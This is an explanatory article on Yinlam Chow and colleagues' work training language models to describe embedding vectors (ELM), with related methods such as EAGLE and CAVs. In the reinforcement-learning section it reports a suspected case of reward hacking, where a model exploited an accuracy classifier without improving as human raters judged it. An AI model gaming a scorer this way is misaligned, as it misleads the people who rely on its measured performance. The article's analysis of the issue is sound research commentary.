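# Yinlam Chow's work on interpreting embedding spaces with large language models

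## Embeddings and the problem of reading them

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained computer system uses to represent a thing, such as a word, a film or a customer. Training gives similar things vectors that are close together. Search engines, recommender systems and language models depend on embeddings, but a person who looks at one sees perhaps a hundred unlabelled decimals.

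In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to take in such a vector and describe in words what it stands for. The paper has nine authors, all at Google Research. Guy Tennenholtz is the first and corresponding author, and Yinlam Chow is the second. Chow's Google Research staff profile lists his main field as risk-sensitive and safe control and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), with personalised recommendation among the applications.

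### From ratings to vectors

A film service holds a large table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a rating wherever a user has left one. Most of the cells are empty, and the recommender has to guess what would go in them. The standard method is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explained while their team was leading the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve that company's predictions. Each user u gets a vector p_u and each film i a vector q_i of the same length. The predicted rating is their dot product, q_i · p_u: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. Nobody fills in the numbers by hand. The computer looks for the ones that make

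Σ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the ratings r_ui that users actually gave. The squared difference is the prediction error. The term with λ keeps the vectors short, so that the model does not simply memorise the table.

Koren and colleagues illustrate the idea with two dimensions and a fictitious user called Gus. The coordinates below are made up but follow their picture. The first number runs from serious (negative) to escapist (positive), and the second from films geared towards women (negative) to films geared towards men (positive). Gus is at (1.0, 0.8). The dot product gives how far his rating is above or below the film's average, which for simplicity is 3.5 stars for every film.

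| Film | Vector | Dot product with Gus | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.90 + 0.56 = 1.46 | about 5 |
| *The Color Purple* | (−0.8, −0.9) | −0.80 − 0.72 = −1.52 | about 2 |
| *Braveheart* | (−0.7, 0.9) | −0.70 + 0.72 = 0.02 | about 3.5 |

Real systems of this kind use more dimensions, typically 20 to 100 according to Koren and colleagues, and the computer finds them without labelling them. Some match comedy versus drama or the amount of action, but Koren and colleagues describe others as "completely uninterpretable". When they plotted the first two dimensions of the Netflix data, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from mainstream formula to quirky independent films. *Annie Hall* landed next to *Citizen Kane*, and it took a third dimension to separate them.

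Labelling every coordinate this way is unreliable because the coordinates are partly a convention, and the meaning is in how the vectors lie relative to one another. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) point out in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that one can rotate every user and film vector together without changing any prediction. A quarter turn of the toy space moves Gus to (−0.8, 1.0) and *Dumb and Dumber* to (−0.7, 0.9). Their dot product is still 1.46, but the first coordinate no longer measures escapism.

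Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length one. It needs care, because Steck and colleagues show that some training objectives also leave the system free to stretch the axes. Doubling the first coordinate of every user vector and halving it for every film vector leaves all predictions unchanged, but raises the cosine similarity of *Dumb and Dumber* and *Braveheart* from 0 to 0.59. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to training that leaves the angles free, and proves that the ambiguity disappears if all vectors must have length one. The formula above also prevents the stretching, because it penalises user and film vectors separately. Steck and colleagues accept this, but leave open whether the resulting similarities best match similarity of meaning.

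Embeddings can be built from text as well as from ratings. Tennenholtz and colleagues built both kinds for films in MovieLens 25M, a public dataset of 25 million ratings that 162,541 users gave to 62,423 films. They made the behavioural embeddings from ratings alone, using a weighted variant of matrix factorisation, so a film's vector reflects its plot only to the extent that the plot affected who liked the film. For the semantic embeddings, they ran plot descriptions and reviews through a text encoder, a language model whose output is a vector, and averaged the results for each film. Two war films with near-identical plots and opposite audiences would lie close together in the semantic space and far apart in the behavioural one. The facts that a description of a vector has to match therefore depend on which space the vector comes from.

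Tennenholtz and colleagues call both sorts domain embeddings, to distinguish them from the embeddings inside a language model. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its first layer converts each token into a vector called a token embedding. Token embeddings have their own space, which the model learned from text, so a film's domain embedding would be meaningless there if it were inserted unchanged. The method therefore uses a small trained network, the adapter, to map domain embeddings into the token embedding space.

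### Maps of the neighbourhood

Before 2023, people who wanted to examine an embedding space most likely drew a map of it. The best-known tool for this is t-SNE, published by Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton in 2008. For each point i, it converts distances into the probability of picking point j as a neighbour, in proportion to exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²), with the width σ_i set so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It computes similar probabilities for points on a flat map and moves those points until the two sets match as closely as possible. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced *UMAP*, a faster alternative that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then seeks a flat layout with much the same links. They argue that it preserves rather more of the large-scale arrangement.

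Both methods aim to keep neighbours together, and their plots support few other conclusions. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a map-based tool for data analysis, ranks the readings of a UMAP plot: nearness is reliable, a large distance shows only that two things are unrelated, and position along the axes means nothing. However, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), researchers commonly read the gaps between clusters as real distances, in plots that do not preserve them.

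Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) gave this warning a mathematical basis in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They proved that for any data set with well-separated clusters, there is an impostor with barely separated clusters that produces exactly the same t-SNE maps. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the output unchanged, and a large enough constant makes the clusters almost disappear from the data. They built such an impostor for a standard data set of 2,638 cells. They also showed the opposite error, in which adding a single point at the centre of a high-dimensional data set could make two real clusters disappear from the map.

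The impostor dataset keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so it is less of a concern for anyone who uses the map only to see that order. But Bergam and colleagues also cite a proof by Snoeck and others that any method that reduces data to a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. A map is a good source of hypotheses to check against distances in the full space.

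Even a perfect map would show only that two films are neighbours. Viewers would have to work out why from what they know about the films, and at a point with no film, they would have no name to recognise.

### A direction for "funny"

Concept activation vectors, or CAVs, start instead with an attribute a person already has in mind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) devised them for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether a network has learned the concept of stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, feeds both to the network, and records the activations, the vectors the network computes internally. A linear classifier then finds a hyperplane (a flat boundary) that separates the striped examples from the random ones. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

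Any set of pictures yields such a vector, even if the pictures have nothing meaningful in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and reject a concept unless its measured effect on the network's outputs is consistent across runs.

*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to film recommenders. Chow is a co-author, and the 2024 paper takes its CAV procedure from this one. The embeddings are learned from ratings alone, and tags are used only afterwards. For "funny", the positive examples are films that a user tagged as funny, and the negative ones are films that the same user tagged with something else. The procedure then finds a vector v that gives the positive examples higher scores v · w, where w is a film's embedding. The better-performing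 versions compare films only within one user's tags, since people may agree on which of two films is funnier but disagree on how funny a film must be to be called funny. On 164 MovieLens tags, this raised accuracy from 73% to 80%.

As a control, Göpfert and colleagues invented a tag for films released in an odd-numbered year, which should have no bearing on anyone's taste. Their standard methods got 51% to 53% of cases right, hardly better than chance. This fits their hypothesis that a recommender learns a direction for an attribute only where the attribute helps to predict what people like. It also implies that behavioural embeddings probably don't contain attributes that have no effect on ratings, in which case no method could recover them.

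To test for tags with several meanings, Göpfert and colleagues merged the tags for parody, satire and dark humour into a single tag, "funny", with each user meaning only one of the three. A single CAV ordered 71% of the film pairs correctly, while separate CAVs for groups of users ordered 87% correctly. Splitting users into groups raises accuracy for any tag (the odd-year control rose from 51% to 59%), but the gain for "funny" was about twice as large.

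They also checked their CAVs against the judgments of 100 people who had compared films directly on 60 attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, single-sense CAVs scored about 0.2 when built from tags and 0.52 when built from the raters' own comparisons. Allowing several senses raised the best scores to 0.39 and 0.67. The later paper by Tennenholtz and colleagues uses single-sense CAVs, with one straight direction per attribute, so its direction for "funny" is a rough average of what different people find funny.

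### Moving through the space

A CAV is also something to steer by. Take a film's embedding w and form

w′ = w + αv,

where α sets the size of the step. The film's score on the attribute rises from v · w to v · w + α‖v‖², and a negative α lowers it. In the toy space, let the CAV for "funny" be (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. *Braveheart* at (−0.7, 0.9) scores −0.02. A step of α = 1 takes it to (0.1, 1.5), with a score of 0.98. The new point has also slid 0.6 further towards films for men, beyond any film in the table, because in this space the direction for "funny" happens to lean that way. Attributes that go together in the data will travel together.

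Göpfert and colleagues applied the step to users. When someone answers a list of recommendations with "more funny", the system adds a multiple of the CAV to that person's vector and recommends again. The recommendations improved as such requests accumulated, but all the users were simulated. In the MovieLens version, they shared the recommender's own definition of each tag, which Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge gave the system an advantage. A straight direction also cannot represent a viewer who likes somewhat violent films but dislikes those that are more or less violent, because a dot product can only keep rising or keep falling along a line. The 2022 paper reports tests of curved alternatives for such cases.

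Interpolation is the other way to reach a new point. Given two embeddings w₁ and w₂, the mixture (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂ moves from the first to the second as α goes from 0 to 1, and α = 0.5 gives the midpoint. Tennenholtz and colleagues mix various films with *Forrest Gump* in this way. The toy space shows why the result is hard to read. The midpoint between *Dumb and Dumber* and *The Color Purple* is (0.05, −0.1), almost at the origin, in the neutral region where Koren and colleagues place *Ocean's 11*. Two coordinates are not enough to tell whether that point is a blend of slapstick and tragedy or a film with no strong character, and a hundred might be enough only if someone could read them.

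### The question

In their 2024 paper, Tennenholtz and colleagues call points like these hypothetical entities, meaning points in the space that correspond to no existing film or user. As an example of their practical use, they imagine an online shop that predicts demand for a product at a point in its embedding space where it has nothing to sell, and wants to know what that product is. A CAV can score the point only for attributes that someone has already thought of and gathered examples for. An ordinary language model needs a name or description to discuss a product, and this product has neither.

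The paper examines whether a language model that receives only a film's embedding can carry out open-ended tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a hostile review, or describing the sort of person who would enjoy the film. It also examines whether the model can do the same for a film that nobody has made.

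## How a language model is trained to read a vector

Only the first layer of a language model, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call E₀, takes tokens as input. It converts them into vectors called token embeddings and passes these to the rest of the model, the main body M₀. M₀ gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling procedure picks one. M₀ will accept any vector of the right length, even one that didn't come from E₀, but it is difficult to supply one that M₀ can use.

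That is the adapter's job. In ELM the adapter E_A is a network with two layers, which in general form computes

E_A(w) = A₂ σ(A₁w + b₁) + b₂,

where w is the domain embedding, A₁ and A₂ are grids of trainable numbers, b₁ and b₂ are trainable offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is as long as a token embedding and fills one position in the prompt. In a request to summarise a film, E₀ supplies the vectors for the words of the request and E_A supplies the one that stands where the title would be. A request to compare two films has two such positions. Everything the model receives about a film has to pass through a single position, and Tennenholtz and colleagues leave adapters that spread a film over several positions for future work.

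Earlier methods also put vectors into prompts. In prefix tuning, researchers steer a model towards a task by training a few vectors, which have no meaning of their own, and placing them before the text. In ELM, the vector comes from another system and stays fixed, while training adjusts the adapter and the language model to fit it. Models that describe photographs also use adapters, but people can write captions for their training by looking at the photographs. Since nobody can read a domain embedding this way, the training text has to come from what people or other models know about the thing the embedding represents.

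### The training objective

A training example consists of an input s, which mixes tokens and domain embeddings, and a target text o. Examples belong to tasks, such as "write a negative review". Training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E_{t∼P_T} E_{(s,o)∼P_t} [ L(M_ELM(s), o) ].

In words: draw a task t, draw an example of it, measure with the loss L how badly the model does, and make the average as small as possible. The standard loss for language models is

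L = − Σ_n log P_θ(o_n | o_1, …, o_{n−1}, s),

which adds up a penalty for each token of the target. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave it 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The model always gets the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

This training needs a set of things, each paired with its vector, but not the system that produced the vectors. Tennenholtz and colleagues do use that system afterwards for testing.

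### The data, and one film from prompt to target

MovieLens 25M contains titles, ratings and tags but no prose, so Tennenholtz and colleagues had PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, write the target texts from the films' titles. ELM is built on PaLM 2-XS, a much smaller model in the same family.

Nineteen of the 24 film tasks concern a single film. Some require facts (a summary, a long description of the plot), some opinions (positive, negative and neutral reviews, five things people hate about the film), and some invention (a funnier, sadder or scarier version, or a pitch to a producer as if the film did not exist). The other five concern pairs of films, for instance three similarities and three differences, or the plot of a new film halfway between two real ones. Two or three of the pair tasks (the paper's descriptions differ) use films that are neighbours in the embedding space, so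 the training depends partly on which films are close together there.

To make a training example from the film *The Derby Stallion* (2005), PaLM 2-L gets the title, a request for a long description of the plot, and an instruction not to name the film. It replies with a story about a young man called Patrick McCardle, who saves up for a colt, names it Soaring Eagle and qualifies for the Kentucky Derby. That reply becomes ELM's training target even if it contains errors, as some do. ELM gets the same request with the film's semantic embedding in place of the title. It doesn't get the instruction about names because it isn't given the title.

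The target begins by saying that the movie is about a young man. That opening would fit thousands of films, so a language model can predict most of it without the vector. Few films have racehorses in them, so the model can give a word like "thoroughbred" a high probability only by using the vector. The adapter presumably learns from errors on such words to map the concept of horse racing from one space to the other. Once the target has mentioned a racehorse, the model can reasonably guess "Kentucky Derby" from the text alone.

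ELM's film prompts contain no information about the film except its vector, so the model has to rely on the vector. In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a related model that writes film recommendations from a written description and the vectors of the film and the user. They warn that a model trained in the ordinary way on such prompts may learn to ignore the vectors, because the text is easier to predict from.

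A second model is trained to turn a user's behavioural embedding into a profile of their tastes. To create the target profiles, Tennenholtz and colleagues picked five films that each user had rated highly and five that the user had rated poorly, then asked PaLM 2-L for ten bullet points about a person with those tastes. The profile for a user who likes *Die Hard 2* and *The Matrix* and dislikes *Predator* and *Mortal Kombat: Annihilation* mentions fast-paced action and an aversion to gore. The input and target match less closely than they do for films, because the embedding reflects all of a user's ratings and the profile reflects only ten. A user who has rated 300 films could get quite different profiles depending on which ten are picked.

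The targets need not come from a language model. In an appendix, Tennenholtz and colleagues repeat the experiment on 5.7 million Amazon reviews of 1.5 million clothing, shoe and jewellery products. For four of the six tasks, the targets are sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews. PaLM 2-L writes only the endorsements and user profiles.

### Two stages of training

At the start of training, E₀ and M₀ already work together, but the adapter's numbers are arbitrary and M₀ can't use its output. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore train only the adapter for the first 20,000 steps, keeping the language model frozen, so the adapter has to learn to produce vectors that the model can already use. They then train both for another 300,000 steps. Each step uses 32 examples, so training uses about 10 million in all. They describe this as roughly seven passes through the data, which implies about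 1.5 million different examples, or close to one per film for each of the 24 tasks.

They call the first stage essential and support this with a toy test. The model receives a vector of two numbers, with no text, and must answer "one" to [1, 0] and "two" to [0, 1]. The test examples are the same as the training examples. When they trained the whole model from the start, it had not learned the task after more than 100,000 steps and always ended up giving the same word for both vectors. When they trained the adapter first, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

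A network of this size can easily map two points to two words, so the failure must lie in the search for good parameters. A model that gives the same answer to every input has in effect stopped using the vector. Jeong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the ELM paper, used the same two stages and also call them pivotal. This is weaker support than it appears because both teams worked with PaLM 2 models. The account of the toy test includes no attempt with other learning rates (the size of each adjustment). In *ctELM*, a re-implementation for clinical trials, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that they could leave out the first stage.

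### Consistency as a reward

The loss above rewards ELM for reproducing PaLM 2-L's wording. It heavily penalizes a description that fits the vector equally well in different words, and it treats PaLM 2-L's text as correct even when that text is wrong about the film. An appendix to the ELM paper describes a remedy that uses reinforcement learning, in which ELM writes a whole text o about a vector w and the training procedure scores the text itself.

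The score r(o; w) is one of the paper's two consistency measures. For films it is semantic consistency, which is how close the text lies to w once the text is itself embedded. For users it is behavioural consistency, or how well the text predicts the user's ratings. The reward arrives only with the token that ends the text, and every earlier token earns zero. The objective is

max_θ E_w E_{o∼P_θ(·|w)} [ r(o; w) − β log( P_θ(o|w) / P_pre(o|w) ) ].

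P_θ is the model in training and P_pre is the model before reinforcement learning. If a text has become ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over texts, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Without it, the model may lose its ability to write while raising its score, for example by producing strings of keywords that embed in the right place.

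The simplest way to optimise this is an algorithm called REINFORCE. It samples a text, computes the reward, and raises or lowers the probability of every token in the text accordingly. The appendix also derives what the best possible model would do at each step. Let Q*(s, a) be the best score, net of later penalties, that the model can expect if it adds token a to the partial text s. The ideal probability of that token is then

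μ*(a|s) ∝ P_pre(a|s) · exp( Q*(s, a) / α ),

where α plays the part of β. Suppose the old model gave two candidate words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the less likely word leads to texts that score 0.2 higher. With α = 0.1 its weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises from 20% to 65%. With α = 1 it rises only to 23%. One can therefore learn Q* first and then train the language model to match these probabilities.

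The ELM paper reports no separate results for any of this. The closest evidence comes from Jeong and colleagues, who used almost the same objective with four other rewards: factual accuracy, appeal, fit to the user, and relevance to the user's stated preferences. They scored accuracy with a classifier that checks whether the film's description supports the text. On 200 test pairs of users and films, reinforcement learning raised that score from 0.54 to 0.71. But when they trained four models on one reward each, the model trained only for accuracy had the highest accuracy score from the classifier (0.76) and the lowest accuracy score from human raters (4.18, against 4.33 to 4.53 for the others). They suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the scorer without getting better at the task.

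A consistency reward could have the same problem. It would also make semantic consistency less useful as a test, because a high score is weaker evidence about a model that was trained on that score.

### EAGLE: searching in text

Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024) reversed the approach in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*. They address what they call a content gap, a point in the embedding space where no film exists but one would please an audience. With ELM, one would first find the best point and then have the model describe it. Their system, EAGLE (Embedding-Aligned Guided Language), starts from the description of a real film and has a language model rewrite it step by step. A separate encoder then embeds the new text to find its position in the space, so EAGLE never has to turn a vector into words.

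They give several reasons for avoiding ELM. Training a large model to interpret embeddings is expensive and may make the model less expressive. The point calculated to be best may also not correspond to any possible film. Real films probably occupy a curved and unknown region of the space, and a search that follows a formula can easily leave it, as happened with *Braveheart* in the toy space. One can restrict the search to small neighbourhoods around real films, but this rules out the more original ideas. One can also estimate the shape of the region from the model that decodes the vectors, but this takes a great deal of computation when the decoder is a language model. Finally, an embedding learned from behaviour may not hold enough meaning to decode.

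This last objection seems to me the most serious for ELM as a method of interpretation, because no amount of computing power or careful searching would resolve it.

 The odd-year control in the work by Göpfert and colleagues points the same way.

In EAGLE, a small language model (Gemini Nano-2, with 3.25 billion parameters) acts as the agent. It reads a film's plot, the reasons people might like or dislike it, and a profile of a user, and proposes one change. A large model, Gemini Pro or Ultra, carries out the change and returns a new description. After five rounds, the encoder places the final text at a point z in the behavioural space, and the agent receives the reward

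U(z) = z_u · z + λ Σ ‖z − z_m‖,

where z_u is the user's vector and the sum runs over the three nearest existing films. The dot product is the predicted rating, and the sum favours points away from existing films.

The agent needs a set of sensible changes to start from. Gemini Ultra wrote 100 for every film, half of them tailored to a particular user. Tennenholtz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate a selection of these changes, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the imitated behavior. They compared three selections: all 100 changes, the changes with the best immediate reward, and ten changes chosen by a "G-optimal design", a method for finding a set whose effects in the embedding space cover all directions about equally well. If every chosen change made films more violent, the agent would have little chance to learn what reward a less violent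 version would receive.

One run starts from *Black Hawk Down* and a user who likes fast, popular action films. The agent gives instructions to shorten the running time, expand a Somali interpreter's role, add action, give the soldiers a mentor and quicken the pace. The result is *Black Hawk Down: Resurgence*, set in 2023, in which a former terrorist called Amina guides an American squad through Mogadishu.

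The ELM learned to describe films from their behavioural embeddings, and then described a high-reward point near an original film. 124 paid raters read the original and altered descriptions in random order, without knowing which was which. They judged which film a given user would prefer, which they would prefer themselves, and how different the two were.

| Method | Computed reward | Chosen for the user | Chosen by raters for themselves | Difference from original |
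|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Imitation only, all changes | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Imitation only, best next step | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Imitation only, G-optimal | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| EAGLE, all changes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| EAGLE, best next step | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| EAGLE, G-optimal | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Raters thought the user would prefer EAGLE's best version to the original 76% of the time, and ELM's version only 31%. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute ELM's result to poor generalisation and to points outside the region of real films. Other differences could explain part of the gap. In the earlier paper, ELM described films from semantic embeddings, which are made from text, but here it worked from ratings alone. Gemini Ultra wrote EAGLE's descriptions, while Tennenholtz and colleagues do not say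 which model served as ELM. EAGLE could also use changes written for particular users, and when the researchers removed those, its share fell from 76% to 54%.

The computed reward does not reliably predict what people like, either. ELM and the "best next step" imitator have almost the same reward, but raters chose the imitator's films twice as often. Training against Gemini Ultra instead of Gemini Pro raised the reward from 0.75 to 0.80, while the raters' own preference fell from 0.74 to 0.66. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4 at test time lowered the reward to 0.65 but raised the share that raters chose for the user to 86%. An agent that could make either one change at a time or five at once got the highest human scores, 88% for the user and 92% for the raters themselves, but its reward was no higher than the ordinary agent's.

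EAGLE's changes raised the utility of films originally rated 1 to 3 by about 30%, but lowered that of films rated 4 or 5 by about 5%. On Amazon products, a variant that searches through many sequences of changes raised the computed reward from 0.45 to 0.69, though a Gemini model replaced the human raters in that test. Some of the Amazon results are odd. For a user whose profile describes a parent buying clothes for a daughter, EAGLE changed a men's undershirt designed to hold a concealed gun by removing every mention of the gun and adding colours to match "your child's wardrobe".

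The EAGLE paper acknowledges that ELM has some advantages. Raters found ELM's films the most different from the originals. EAGLE can reach only the parts of the space that some written instruction leads to, and there may be directions that no instruction produces. It also takes a lot of compute to train, with each agent needing five to seven days on the equivalent of 16 high-end A100 processors, plus calls to Gemini. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might work best.

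Once trained, ELM needs only a vector to describe it. EAGLE searches for a text that earns a high reward, and has no means of describing an arbitrary vector. One could define the reward as closeness to a chosen vector and have the agent edit text toward it, but the paper does not test this, and it would require an encoder that can embed new text in the space.

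## How the descriptions were tested

Anyone who knows a film can judge whether a description fits it, but a description of a point halfway between two films can only be checked against the vector. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore used human raters for real films and devised two automatic scores that also work for hypothetical entities.

### Two kinds of consistency

To compute semantic consistency, the encoder that made the semantic embeddings, called P here, turns ELM's text o about a vector w back into a vector. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

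SC(o, w) = cos(P(o), w).

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8) and the text is embedded at (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For a text embedded at (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6.

For behavioural consistency, a separate program embeds ELM's profile of a user and a set of films with the text encoder, then ranks the films by how close they are to the profile. The researchers compare this ranking with the user's own ratings, for example with Spearman's rank correlation,

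ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of films and d is the difference between a film's positions in the two rankings. If the user's order is A, B, C, D and the profile gives A, C, B, D, then B and C are each one place off, Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. For a description of a film, the program ranks users instead, and the researchers compare the result with the ratings those users gave the film.

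A low behavioural score can mean that the ranking program failed to match an accurate profile to the right films. Missing ratings also complicate the score, because a film the user never rated counts as zero stars, below the films the user hated. The average MovieLens user has rated only about 154 of the films, so the score may depend a good deal on whether the text predicts what people have watched rather than what they liked.

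### Results for real films

The automatic scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen test examples about films that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe as held out from training. For the human evaluation, they recruited 100 paid raters to judge 40 of ELM's texts for each task. Raters read the film's plot and then ELM's text, and marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the text fitted the plot, was coherent, and fulfilled the task (for example, that a sadder version was sadder). The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1.

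Semantic consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 over the 24 tasks. Behavioural consistency was between 0.76 and 0.96 on 21 of them, but only 0.46 to 0.48 on the three that involve a film's nearest neighbours. A few of the tasks show how the scores relate to the raters' opinions:

| Task | Semantic consistency | Behavioural consistency | Fits the plot (raters) | Does its job (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
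| Pitch to a producer | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Summary | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Neutral review | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Sadder version | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Similarities and differences of two random films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Common features of two neighbouring films | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

In the last two rows, the automatic scores disagree with the raters. When ELM compared two random films, both scores were respectable but the raters thought the comparisons were poor. When it listed what two neighbouring films had in common, both scores were the lowest of any task but the raters were very satisfied. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on pairs to the difficulty of discussing two embeddings at once. This fits the raters' judgement of the random pairs but not of the neighbours. The training texts suggest another reason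 for the neighbours' low scores. PaLM 2-L's sample answer for *Broken* and *Starred Up* is that both are British dramas, came out in the 2010s and are rated 7.3 on IMDb. A reader may find such an answer good, but it contains too little about either film to be placed near that film in the embedding space.

Descriptions can also score highly while containing a lot of invention. The average semantic consistency for the "funnier" task was 0.88. The sample form for this task shows the plot of *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, in which a cartoon rabbit accused of murder hires a detective. In the funnier version, a crime boss called Egghead has a scientist kidnapped to build a weapon, and a rabbit, a fox and a bear save the city.

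How good a cosine of about 0.9 is depends on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026) points out in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that each model's scores fall within their own narrow range. Tennenholtz and colleagues also don't report what a description of the wrong film would score for comparison.

ELM's scores can be roughly compared with those of Vec2Text, a method for recovering the exact text behind an embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* on an encoder of much the same type as ELM's. One network guesses the text from the vector. A second network improves the guess, using the guess's embedding, the target embedding and the difference between them. After 50 rounds of correction, with a search that keeps the best candidates from each round, Vec2Text reproduced 92% of 32-token passages word for word. The first guesses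 had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target embeddings, but none was exactly right, and only about two thirds of their tokens matched the originals. ELM's scores are therefore compatible with texts that have the right subject and many wrong details.

The behavioural scores are puzzlingly high. A typical MovieLens film has ratings from about one user in 400. If the researchers had drawn users at random and counted missing ratings as zero, nearly all the users would be tied, and the usual version of Spearman's correlation could not exceed about 0.1. A score of 0.8 would require at least 29% of the sampled users to have rated the film. The researchers presumably picked users who had rated it, or treated ties specially, but they don't say which. The scores can therefore be used to compare the tasks with each other, but not to judge how well ELM's texts predict ratings in general.

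On the Amazon clothing data, semantic consistency was 0.89 to 0.96, behavioural consistency was 0.81 to 0.94, and raters scored the fit with the product or user at 0.76 to 0.91. Raters also judged the real product texts and reviews, and often scored ELM's texts higher. The quality of the data may be part of the reason, since one sample form has two descriptions of a men's wallet under the title of a women's watch.

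### Films and users that do not exist

Tennenholtz and colleagues made hypothetical films by averaging the embeddings of training films with that of *Forrest Gump*. For the midpoint with *Inglourious Basterds*, ELM listed a powerful anti-war message and a suspenseful story about "a man with a low IQ who achieves great things" among the film's strengths. For the midpoint with *I, Robot*, it wrote a plot about Charlie, a gentle and naive man in a small South Carolina town in 1983. He finds a damaged robot in a crashed spaceship, repairs it, and goes on the run with it when a government agent comes to destroy it.

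They then varied the mixture. Semantic consistency stayed high all the way between the two films and tended to be lower for points farther from both. They expected the lower consistency, since such points may lie outside the region of real films.

For comparison, they asked PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, two leading models of 2023, to do the same tasks without the vector. For films, they named the two films in the prompt, gave an example that ELM had written for another pair, and asked for a text about the mixture "in the same embedding space". For users, they gave the models two written profiles and asked for an interpolation of them in ten bullet points. Both models scored significantly lower than ELM on consistency.

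This comparison shows that blending two titles is a poor substitute for reading the midpoint. The embedding of a sensible blend of two plots can be some way from the average of the two vectors, and an instruction to write in "the same embedding space" gives a model no information about where that average is. But the comparison can't show that ELM is better at describing films, because the score measures closeness to the midpoint, and only ELM was given its position. ELM had also trained on about 1.5 million texts of the required kind, while the other models had one example at most. A stronger baseline would be a text-only model that sees descriptions of the midpoint's nearest neighbours, or one that can embed its draft and revise it, much as EAGLE does.

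The last set of tests moved vectors along CAVs. For films, semantic consistency generally fell as the steps got longer. For users, behavioural consistency rose, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call perhaps surprising. No real ratings exist for a hypothetical user, so they used the recommender's predicted ratings as the truth. They also switched the score to NDCG, which gives most weight to getting the top of the ranking right.

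Their explanation is that the shifted users become more predictable, and the arithmetic supports it. If a user has vector p and a film has vector q, then after a step of size α along the CAV v the predicted rating is

(p + αv) · q = p · q + α(v · q).

The first term reflects the user's own tastes. The second depends only on how strongly the film has the attribute, and it dominates once α is large. If v is the direction for "funny", every user's ranking approaches the same list of films from funniest to least funny, and "likes funny films" becomes an almost complete profile. The scores can therefore rise without any improvement in ELM's descriptions. The researchers computed scores for random rankings and for PaLM 2-L's original profiles only for users who had not moved, so the later scores have no baseline.

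In one example, a user's original profile lists a taste for foreign films and for dark, suspenseful ones, and a dislike of comedies. After a step towards "funny", ELM's profile includes a liking for humour, as intended, but it also adds a dislike of dark or depressing films and no longer mentions foreign ones. Some of these extra changes may come from correlations between attributes in the data. But PaLM 2-L wrote the "before" profile from film titles and ELM wrote the "after" profile from a vector, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the step. Comparing ELM's profiles of the user's vector before and after the step would have settled this.

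### An independent test on clinical trials

In January 2026, Ondov and colleagues at Yale published ctELM, the first version of the method with open code. They built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available 8-billion-parameter language model, and trained it to read embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts. The abstracts came from a public collection, with 190,654 for training and 2,500 for testing.

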